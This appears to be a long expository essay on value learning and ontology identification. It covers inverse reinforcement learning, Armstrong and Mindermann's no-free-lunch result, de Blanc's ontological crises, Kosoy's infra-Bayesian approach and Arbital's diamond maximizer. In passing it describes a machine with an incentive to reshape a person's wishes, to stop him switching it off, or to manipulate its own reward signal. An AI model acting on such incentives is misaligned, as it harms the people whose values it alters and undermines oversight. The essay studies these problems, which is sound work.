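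In the hard problem, the machine correctly treats human values as the thing to learn, but it is still uncertain about them and has the power to change them. It then has an incentive to make people want something easier to provide. Even a small doubt can be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Suppose a machine can leave a man as he is, which is worth 40 by his present values, or it can turn him into someone who loves watching a coloured light. If it changes him, his life will still be worth 39 by his present values. The machine is 99 per cent sure that only those values count, but it allows a 1 per cent chance that the new wish would really be his, in which case satisfying it would be worth 200. The expected value of changing him is

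0.99 × 39 + 0.01 × 200 = 40.61

which is more than 40, so the machine changes him. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Armstrong and Mindermann's. Since the machine gets to choose the new wish, it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and costs little by the old values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the man doesn't pursue his own goals perfectly, the machine gains even without the doubt, because it could take him over and make him pursue them perfectly.

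Demski suggests that the machine could always serve the person's current values. It would then gain nothing by changing his later values, but its goal would shift whenever he changed his mind. Alternatively, it could serve the values he had when he switched it on. This goal is stable, but the machine might stop him from switching it off later.

### A stranger in Mumbai

A machine can try to infer what people value just by watching what they choose, without asking them for ratings. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*, and machine-learning researchers call the method *inverse reinforcement learning*. Wentworth argues that this method cannot uncover everything a person values, even if that person perfectly maximises expected utility.

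Suppose a man's utility is

u = f(X₁) + w·X₂

where X₁ is everything his choices affect, X₂ is the happiness of a woman in Mumbai whom he will never meet, and w is how much he cares about it. None of his actions touches X₂, so the second term cancels whenever he compares two of them, like the milk bottles in the choice of lunch. His choices are therefore the same for every w, and nobody who watches him can work out what it is.

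Say he walks to work or takes the bus, with f equal to 6 for walking and 4 for the bus. X₂ is 1 if the woman is happy and 0 if she isn't, and he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she is happy.

| w | Expected utility of walking | Expected utility of the bus | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 11 | Walk |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Walk |
| −10 | −1 | −3 | Walk |

In the last row, he wants her to be miserable. He still walks to work, and he would act the same way in every other situation he faces.

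An observer could learn w by giving him a new kind of choice, such as a button that makes the woman happier but leaves him somewhat worse off. Decision theorists add a vast number of such choices when they prove that choices determine a utility function. As Demski notes, Savage's theorem, a well-known example, assumes that a person has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Many of those assignments are nonsensical, and nobody could ever face them as options.

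The value of w matters once a machine that can affect things the man can't acts on his behalf. Suppose it finds a plan that raises f(X₁) by 1 and lowers X₂ by 0.2. By his values, the plan is good if w is below 5 and bad if w is above 5, and the machine can't tell which from anything he has ever done.

### A name on a spacecraft

A customer who pays to have his name etched on a plaque aboard a departing spacecraft at least makes a choice, and his payment is evidence that he wants something. But he may never learn whether the name is there, so his later contentment is no evidence that he got what he wanted, and nobody could settle a bet on whether he did.

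His choice of firm can mislead an observer too. Suppose one firm charges $1,000 and etches 99 per cent of the names that customers order, while another charges $900 and etches only half. The man believes that both etch 99 per cent, so he hires the cheaper one. An observer who assumes that his beliefs are accurate and that he maximises expected value in dollars cannot explain this choice. He would have to value the plaque at $1,800 or more to pay $900 for an even chance of getting it, but at no more than about $204 to turn down the better firm for a saving of $100. An observer who knows the man's actual beliefs can conclude that the plaque is worth at least $909 to him.

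Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that they know either the rewards or the beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis servers. It is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of his beliefs, researchers can then infer from his choices of where to serve how he thinks each direction affects his chances of winning. To recover rewards, researchers can instead assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, but this assumption is false for the plaque buyer.

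Even when the observer knows how the environment works and the person acts well, the reward function isn't unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines it only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. For example, a reward function could add five points when a walker enters a park and subtract five when she leaves. If later rewards aren't discounted, this doesn't change the total for any walk from her door to the shop. Her best route therefore stays the same, and an observer can't tell from it whether she likes being in the park.

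Inferring a person's preferences raises other difficulties if she is still learning how to get what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study learners whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and learners who come to choose better actions more often than worse ones. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring these learners' preferences, and show that other guarantees are impossible.

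### Does the simplest explanation win?

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether simplicity would be enough to find a person's preferences when nobody knows how rational she is. They assumed an observer who perfectly knew the environment and the person's *policy* π (what she would do in every situation), so more data could not help.

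They then split the policy into two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants, and a *planner* p turns any reward function into behaviour, with all her skills, biases and mistakes. The observer looks for a pair that reproduces the policy:

p(R) = π

Without further assumptions, R could be any reward function. For every policy π and every reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. An observer who sees the birch owner water her tree on dry days can therefore attribute any wish to her by assuming a strange enough planner. A machine that acts on the wrong guess may do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

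Simplicity seems the natural way to rule out strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. But three absurd accounts of the birch owner turn out to be very short:

- She wants nothing, and follows her routine regardless.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
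- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these absurd pairs needs to be only slightly longer than the policy itself. No pair can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function recovers the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore all close to the minimum length.

A fourth account reverses both halves of the sensible pair. It negates the reward function and uses a planner that negates any reward function it is given before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, but on this account the woman wants her birch dead and waters it because she is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. A machine that adopted this account would cut down the tree. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer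 either.

These results depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language that writes the sensible pair as the single character 0 and makes every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward, take only a short program. "About as simple" also allows small differences in length. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, a sensible pair ten bits shorter than its rival would be about a thousand times as probable. But nothing guarantees an advantage of that size, since instructions to seek rewards need not be shorter than instructions to avoid penalties.

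Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that a sensible pair would have to specify the exact size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

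This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy. If the birch owner's brain does contain something like wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest description of her behaviour might include both. Similarly, the shortest description of where the planets will be includes the laws of motion, even though one could list the positions. The result about the reversed pair doesn't need the conjecture, and the comparison with physics doesn't hold for it. Two minus signs that cancel out in a theory of the planets leave every prediction unchanged, but the machine takes the woman's reward function out of the pair and maximises it on its own, so the sign matters.

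Looking inside the person's head might help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and decides to call. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want to win his money and judge her chances from the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge her chances from his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read her algorithm could tell whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the variable labelled "cards" really stands for the cards, so the pointers problem arises again for the symbols in Alice's brain.

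### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observing behaviour, about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. Designers could try to build them into a machine. They would have to decide whose assumptions to use where cultures differ, but hardly anyone would say that a woman who waters her tree every dry evening is trying to kill it.

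One could also ask people. The man on his way to work can say that he hopes strangers in Mumbai are happy. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies, because what he says is part of his policy, and the absurd accounts reproduce his words along with everything else he does. The machine must also assume that people usually mean what they say. With that modest assumption, his answer is good evidence that w is positive, but little evidence of how large w is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

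Asking the raters in words would also have helped with the hidden genocide. They judged pictures, but they could just as easily have said that they don't want mass killings to happen, reported or not. Language lets people talk about latent variables directly, but the machine still has to work out what in its own model counts as a mass killing.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could also infer some of a person's values from their other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this without seeing how the cousin behaves around scorpions, because the cousin almost certainly values other things, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx calls this structure *generative* because a few basic values, together with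 beliefs about causes, yield values for any number of outcomes, including ones that have never occurred.

In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen. Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −10 to having flu and 0 to not having it, and thinks that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The impact of the vaccination is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. If the injection itself is worth −0.1 to her, being vaccinated is worth 0.5 overall. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to her choice might produce a reward function in which being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. That reward function would give no reason to infer that she wants to avoid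 flu, or that she would also like some other means of avoiding it.

This would help a machine predict what people think of many disasters that nobody has lived through. But it doesn't recover w. The stranger's happiness makes no difference to anything else the man cares about, so every Impact term is zero, and its value to him is just its intrinsic value. A machine might infer from his kindness to friends and neighbours that he cares about people in general. That inference is reasonable, but it extends his values by resemblance, whereas de Font-Reaulx's method works from ends to means. His behaviour is equally compatible with caring only about people he knows.

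De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is a person who values smoking because he thinks it does his health almost no harm, and who otherwise wouldn't smoke. Suppose the pleasure is worth 2 to him and serious illness −50. If he thinks smoking adds 1 percentage point to his risk of illness, smoking is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to him. If it really adds 20 points, the same formula gives 2 − 10 = −8. This information doesn't settle whether a machine should buy him cigarettes.

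## A corridor that turns out to be longer

A smoker who learns the true risk of illness can keep his list of outcomes and correct the probabilities. But if an agent discovers that the list itself was wrong, its utility function assigns numbers to states it no longer believes in. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and worked through a small example. Kosoy, in her review of *The Pointers Problem*, considers his problem very similar to Wentworth's. In de Blanc's version, a single agent replaces its own model, so nobody has to decide whose beliefs a helper should use.

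De Blanc first considers an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum ontology, its new model may contain no atoms. A machine told to make diamonds could have the same problem. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's percepts, since the set of possible percepts stays the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may manipulate the signal, much as the bridge-building machine could play a film to its own camera.

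### Two models of one corridor

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc writes both pictures as *finite state models*. A finite state model has a finite set of hidden states, which here are the cells. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of every next state from every current one. An output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. In the old model, the matrix for a step to the right is:

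| Next cell | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third cells both give the reading "neither", so the agent can tell them apart only by walking to an end and counting.

The old utility function assigns no number to a fifth cell, and the fourth cell is no longer at the end. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should go to the new right end. He allows, as a bit of a stretch, that it might stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than it expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

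### Looking for a map

De Blanc's method is to find a function φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The agent then values a new state by translating it and looking up the old utility:

U∘φ : O₁ → ℝ

This is the conversion t from the discussion of the type error, except that it starts from another model instead of the world. De Blanc lets φ be *stochastic*, so it can map a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new state's utility is then the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

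He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match up the labels, and if they are nearly identical, φ should nearly do so.

To find such a map, he also looks for a second map, φ⁻¹, in the other direction. It can't be a true inverse here, because five states don't fit into four without loss. He asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict a step to the right in the new corridor, the agent should be able to translate its position into the old corridor with φ, take the step there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict the same sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

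De Blanc measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares a true probability distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite when Q gives no chance to something that P allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The whole criterion is to choose φ and φ⁻¹ so as to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

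(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version above follows de Blanc's prose.)

He searched for the minimum by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The program got stuck in several different local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
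|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end cell maps to the old end cell on the same side, its neighbour maps to that old cell's neighbour, and the new middle cell is split about equally between the two old middle cells. Since U is 1 only for the old fourth cell, U∘φ (the bottom row of the table) is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which matches de Blanc's intuition.

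He also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the round trip recovers the new third cell with a probability of only 0.276. The old model also predicts moves from that cell badly. A step to the right leads to the fourth cell, but the translated prediction gives that outcome a 36 per cent chance and the right end a 50 per cent chance.

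### Standing in the old third cell

The corridor is an easy test because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. The sensor reads "right end" at the goal in both models, so a map that matched the new right end to any other position in the old model would predict the wrong reading. A goal defined over percepts, the approach that de Blanc rejected, would give the same answer without a map.

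A goal of standing in the old third cell is harder, since that cell looks just like the second. De Blanc doesn't try this goal or a third one, under which each cell is worth one point more than the cell to its left, but his φ is enough to calculate the results for both.

| Goal in the old corridor | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
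| Third cell (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Further right is better (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1.495 | 2 | 3 |

The old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the third cell is still two steps from the left end, but the cell one step from the right end is now the fourth. De Blanc's criterion favours the fourth because it checks predictions one step at a time, and one step right from there gives the "right end" reading, as it did from the old third cell. But an agent might have wanted the old third cell because of a lamp, absent from both models, that stands two steps from the left-hand door. It would then want the new third cell.

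How the agent made its discovery might also settle the matter. If it had overlooked a cell between the second and the third, the old third cell is now the fourth, but if the overlooked cell was just before the right end, the old third cell is still the third. The criterion ignores this evidence because it compares only the two finished models.

The figure of 0.496 is harder to justify. Let p be the share of the new third cell that φ assigns to the old second cell, with the rest going to the old third, and keep de Blanc's φ⁻¹ fixed. The translated model gives the correct result of a step to the right a probability of 0.715p, and the correct result of a step to the left a probability of 0.715(1 − p). As these moves have only one true outcome each, the two divergences add up to

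−ln(0.715p) − ln(0.715(1 − p))

which is smallest at p = ½ and infinite if p is 0 or 1. The other terms that contain p are balanced around almost the same point. The corridor is symmetrical, so the small departure from one half presumably comes from the search.

So the logarithm forces the map to divide the third cell. If we instead measured error by, say, the probability that the prediction puts on wrong cells, the two errors would add up to (1 − 0.715p) + (1 − 0.715(1 − p)) = 1.285 whatever p is, and every way of dividing the third cell would be equally good. In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, given that it isn't symmetric. The choice of measure affects how the map divides the third cell, so it can determine what the agent wants.

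It also affects what the agent does. The agent can't stand still away from the ends, so in the old corridor the best it could do was step in and out of the third cell, for an average utility of 0.5. In the new corridor, it can pace between the third and fourth cells and average 0.748. Pacing between the fourth and fifth would average only 0.5. So the agent does better by its own measure merely because the corridor is longer.

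Expected utility averages over outcomes because the agent doesn't know which one will occur, but an agent in the new third cell may know exactly where it is. The 0.496 measures how much two cells resemble each other, and nothing in the original goal implies that a cell that half resembles another is worth half as much.

### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it works only for one class of ontologies and becomes computationally infeasible for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their ontologies change.

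His set-up has two kinds of uncertainty, about which model is right and about which state the world is in. In another of his open questions, he considers merging them into a single model in which only some states have utilities. The agent would then have to extend those utilities to the rest.

One reader in the discussion thread thought that any search for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. The third cell supports a narrower complaint about de Blanc's method, which assumes that states with similar roles in two models also have similar value. The method also picks the best available map however poor it is, and de Blanc sets no threshold at which the agent should conclude that its old goal no longer refers to anything.

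### A map in every hypothesis

Kosoy's proposal, introduced above with the thirsty birch, avoids the search for a map. It builds on the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the agent acts, and its action and the current state of the world determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent gets an observation that may not reveal the state. De Blanc's corridor models are POMDPs.

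In Kosoy's version, the coarse model can give a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions any of which might be right, instead of exact probabilities. A post on *crisp supra decision processes* illustrates this with a population of Sumatran tigers. If conservationists do nothing, the chance that the tigers die out within a year depends on how well their habitats are connected, which is hard to measure. The conservationists' best estimate is 20 per cent at low connectivity and 8 per cent at higher connectivity, so they can work with the whole range from 8 to 20 per cent.

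A planner with a credal set can't compute a single expected utility for each choice. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that the planner instead finds each choice's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then picks the choice for which this is highest. It plans as if an adversary selected the distribution. Kosoy calls a POMDP with such sets an infra-POMDP.

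For the corridor, the coarse model could have three states: left end, middle and right end. The reward r is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. A step to the right from the middle leads either to the middle again or to the right end, and the model allows any probability from 0 to 1 for each. Every detailed hypothesis comes with its interpretation map ι:

| Hypothesis | Left end | Middle | Right end | r∘ι |
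|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 1 | 2, 3 | 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Five cells | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

The map has to respect the dynamics. Roughly, if the agent predicts the result of an action in a detailed state and translates that result with ι, the coarse model must allow the translated result. Both hypotheses meet this condition, as would a corridor of a hundred cells.

The agent can start out nearly certain that the corridor has four cells, walk along it, count five, and update its probabilities in the ordinary way. This causes no crisis, because the reward was defined for the five-cell hypothesis from the start. The agent uses the detailed hypotheses to make predictions and the coarse model only to give the reward its meaning. If it planned for the worst case with the coarse model alone, it couldn't count on ever reaching the right end, because in that model the middle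 could go on forever.

The coarse model has to be loose. If a designer used the exact four-cell corridor as the coarse model, no interpretation map would exist for a five-cell corridor. The first three cells of the longer corridor would have to map to the first three of the shorter one, and the fourth would have to map to the shorter corridor's right end, where the sensor gives a different reading. The prior could not include the five-cell hypothesis, so an agent that counted five cells would see something it had considered impossible.

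This approach also gives the old third cell a definite reward. If the coarse model has a state for "next to the right end", the new fourth cell gets reward 1. If it has one for "two steps from the left end", the new third cell does. The designer has to choose between them in advance, whereas under de Blanc's criterion the structure of the models determines the choice. De Blanc's map can also be computed before a crisis. He suggests that in practice a programmer could specify a utility function for one ontology and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. The main difference is that de Blanc computes the map from the two models, while Kosoy makes it part of each hypothesis.

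Kosoy's method therefore needs no arbitrary measure of mismatch, but it relies on the designer's coarse model for everything to do with value. She takes up this weakness in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a later survey of her research programme, where she asks why the real world should agree with an ontology that is only a subjective feature of the agent's values. She proposes looking for *undogmatic* ontologies, which are compatible with any sequence of observations the agent could receive. Such ontologies are tricky to combine with rewards that the agent can learn to pursue and that don't reduce to a function of its observations, although a later note links to a way of constructing many examples.

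Kosoy's review also mentions an alternative without a fixed coarse model of this kind. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that cover both physical states and computations, and the ontology of the physical states may differ between hypotheses. Kosoy isn't sure it is reasonable to apply this theory to people.

### Rewards that an experiment can check

A reward can be well defined in every hypothesis and still be impossible to learn to pursue. Kosoy showed this in an earlier essay, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, with an example in which two states look exactly alike but only one brings a reward. The agent has two actions and doesn't know which leads to the rewarded state. If the reward is 1 and the odds are even, the agent can expect an average of ½ per step, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1. The agent can't close this gap through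 experience, because every step looks the same.

Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no effect anyone could observe. She contrasts it with Alice in Dominica, who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but somebody could check it.

To exclude the first kind of value and keep the second, Kosoy defines states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* specifies, for every course of action, the probabilities of everything the agent might then observe. Two states that no experiment can distinguish are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. If a state is indistinguishable from a lottery between two others, its reward must be the average of their rewards, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Kosoy proves that, for every continuous reward function of this kind, some experiment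 gives an estimate of the current reward that is correct on average.

The experiment may ruin what the agent is trying to produce. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look at them, but this makes the machinery inside move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The machine has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. Kosoy proves a bound on how much the agent loses while it learns in a simpler setting, where it observes the full state but not how valuable that state is. One of her examples is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight, but it has to find out which is heavier.

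She presents this as a way to avoid de Blanc's problem, since a reward function over instrumental states applies to any ontology that predicts observations. She doubts that his translated utility functions have the required form, and sees no reason why they should. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a trade-off between her two approaches. A reward defined on a coarse model is easy to write down, but it is harder to show that an agent can learn to pursue it. For instrumental rewards, she has the learning result but no simple, natural way to write them down. She hopes that a formal link between the two approaches would combine their advantages.

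In the corridor, an instrumental state amounts to the number of steps to each end. The old third cell is (2, 1) because it is two steps from the left end and one from the right. The five cells of the longer corridor are (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). None of the old states is among them, not even the right end, which was (3, 0). A reward for being two steps from the left end and a reward for being one step from the right end are both legitimate, and the agent could check either by walking. The two rewards agree on every cell of the old corridor, so nothing the agent did there could show which one its designer meant.

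## A machine told to make diamonds

De Blanc could print both models of his corridor in full and compare them cell by cell, but a more capable machine learns its own model of the whole world, and its designers have to state its goal before they have seen that model. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment, shows that this is difficult even when the goal is simple and exact, unlike human values, which are complicated and often vague. The machine it describes has all the computing power it could need, and its only task is to make as much diamond as physics allows.

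Arbital defines a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons and any number of neutrons. The atom counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The machine's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. Graphite and methane add no utility, because each atom in graphite bonds to only three others and the carbon atom in methane bonds only to hydrogen.

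The easiest version of the exercise also removes some of the puzzles of embedded agents, since the machine's computer is sealed off from the rest of the universe and the machine meets no other agents like itself. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argues that the goal is still hard to specify, because the designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and a definition in terms of protons could rest on incomplete physics. Even if they do know, they can't tell how the machine will represent it.

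### Programs that predict a webcam

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every computer program that could be generating its experience. Each takes the agent's actions as input and predicts the next observation, including a reward. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards the programs that predict wrongly and picks the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but a variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

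Suppose a designer wants to replace the reward with a count of diamonds. The machine receives images of the world from a webcam, and very different programs could predict the same images. One might keep a list of atoms and calculate how light bounces off them. Another, in Arbital's example, might simulate a different universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and then induce that civilisation to predict the webcam's output. To count diamonds with the second program, the utility function would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond. This would succeed only if the civilisation had already worked out how many diamonds there were.

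There is no general rule for getting from an arbitrary program to a number of diamonds. The designer knows what a program's inputs and outputs mean, because the inputs match the machine's actions and the outputs match what its webcam sees, but the steps in between have no fixed meaning. A goal defined over the outputs would be easy to write, but the machine could satisfy it with pictures of diamonds.

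### A universe of classical atoms

The designer could instead allow only hypotheses with a known format. Arbital gives the example of designers who, like chemists in 1900, know about atoms but not nuclei. Their machine, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

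The designers also supply a rule for turning simulated light at the webcam into predicted pictures. The machine can then update its probabilities in the usual way and choose the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

This should work as long as the evidence fits classical atoms. Then the machine observes experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, but a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is therefore that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates our physics and controls what the webcam shows.

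On this hypothesis, a diamond in the laboratory is only data in the computer's memory. The utility function counts type-6 objects in the universe outside the simulation, so turning a tonne of graphite into diamond adds no utility unless it affects the carbon out there. The machine would prefer an action with a one-in-a-million chance of adding a single atom of diamond to the outer universe. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the machine would actually do.

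If Kosoy's corridor agent were given too rigid a coarse model, it would at least observe something its model ruled out. AIXI-atomic never would, because its hypotheses can explain any evidence by adding a computer that produces it.

Giving the machine hypotheses about nuclei would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it assigns them a probability q, but its utility function returns the same number c for every universe without fundamental carbon atoms. The expected utility of an action is then

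q·c + (1 − q)·E[diamond | a, classical atoms]

If the action doesn't affect q, the first term is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the machine's choice. The machine could be 99.9999 per cent sure of quantum physics and still base its actions only on the 0.0001 per cent chance that it is wrong. Arbital concludes that a machine that cares only about universes with fundamental carbon behaves the same as one that believes only in such universes.

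Designers today could define diamond in terms of quantum fields. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them.

### Carbon with two extra neutrons

Most people would expect a sensible machine to conclude that carbon atoms had always been six-proton nuclei with electrons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the general task *utility rebinding*, which means redefining the terms of a utility function so that it applies to a new model, and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's translation map is arguably a candidate, though only for tiny models.

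Even with a formula, someone would have to decide what counts as carbon. The old model had one kind of carbon atom. The new one has several, including carbon-12, with six neutrons, and carbon-14, with eight. Both form the same kinds of chemical bond. If T₁₂ and T₁₄ are the total times that the two kinds of atom spend in diamond, the rebound utility function is

u = T₁₂ + w·T₁₄

and the old goal doesn't determine w. A designer who cared about the pattern of bonds would set w to 1, while a purist might set it to 0. A third designer might always have measured diamond by weight. When every carbon atom weighed the same, counting atoms and weighing them ranked all outcomes identically. Now the weight measure gives w = 14/12, or about 1.17. Arbital's definition avoids the question by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that.

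Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds turn out to have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can reason from ends to means and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if scientists agreed on all these facts, people would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, and more neuroscience might not settle it.

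A machine that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question as a side effect, perhaps without anyone noticing, so rebinding can itself be a value judgement. Arbital suggests separating the routine part, such as making sure that at least carbon-12 still counts, from finding doubtful cases and asking about them. Doubtful cases matter even if they are rare today, because a powerful machine can make whatever its definition favours.

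### A model that designers can read

Designers could avoid AIXI's opaque programs by requiring hypotheses in a language they can read. Arbital's example is the *dynamic Bayesian network*, a causal diagram of the kind described earlier, repeated for every moment in time. "The cause of this picture" has a meaning in such a network, but not in an arbitrary program. The best hypothesis might already contain diamond as a category, say number 803,844 on a list that the utility function could search.

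But a language general enough to describe our universe can probably also describe a computer that simulates it. If the winning network did that, the diamonds would be hidden again, as they were from AIXI-atomic. The approach relies on the simplest accurate hypothesis representing diamonds explicitly, which nobody has proved it will. One recent informal proposal would go further and admit only hypotheses whose internal structure resembles simple patterns in the sense data. A program that describes dog-shaped patches of pixels should then be similar to one that describes dogs. This would exclude the simulated civilisation, but it assumes that the things people value have roughly the same structure as their appearances.

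Designers would still have to find the right category. They could search for it by description, such as things made of three kinds of part, six of each, that bond to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed, but it would fail if the new model no longer had parts that fitted the description. A description that required six neutrons would also exclude carbon-14, even though nobody had decided to exclude it.

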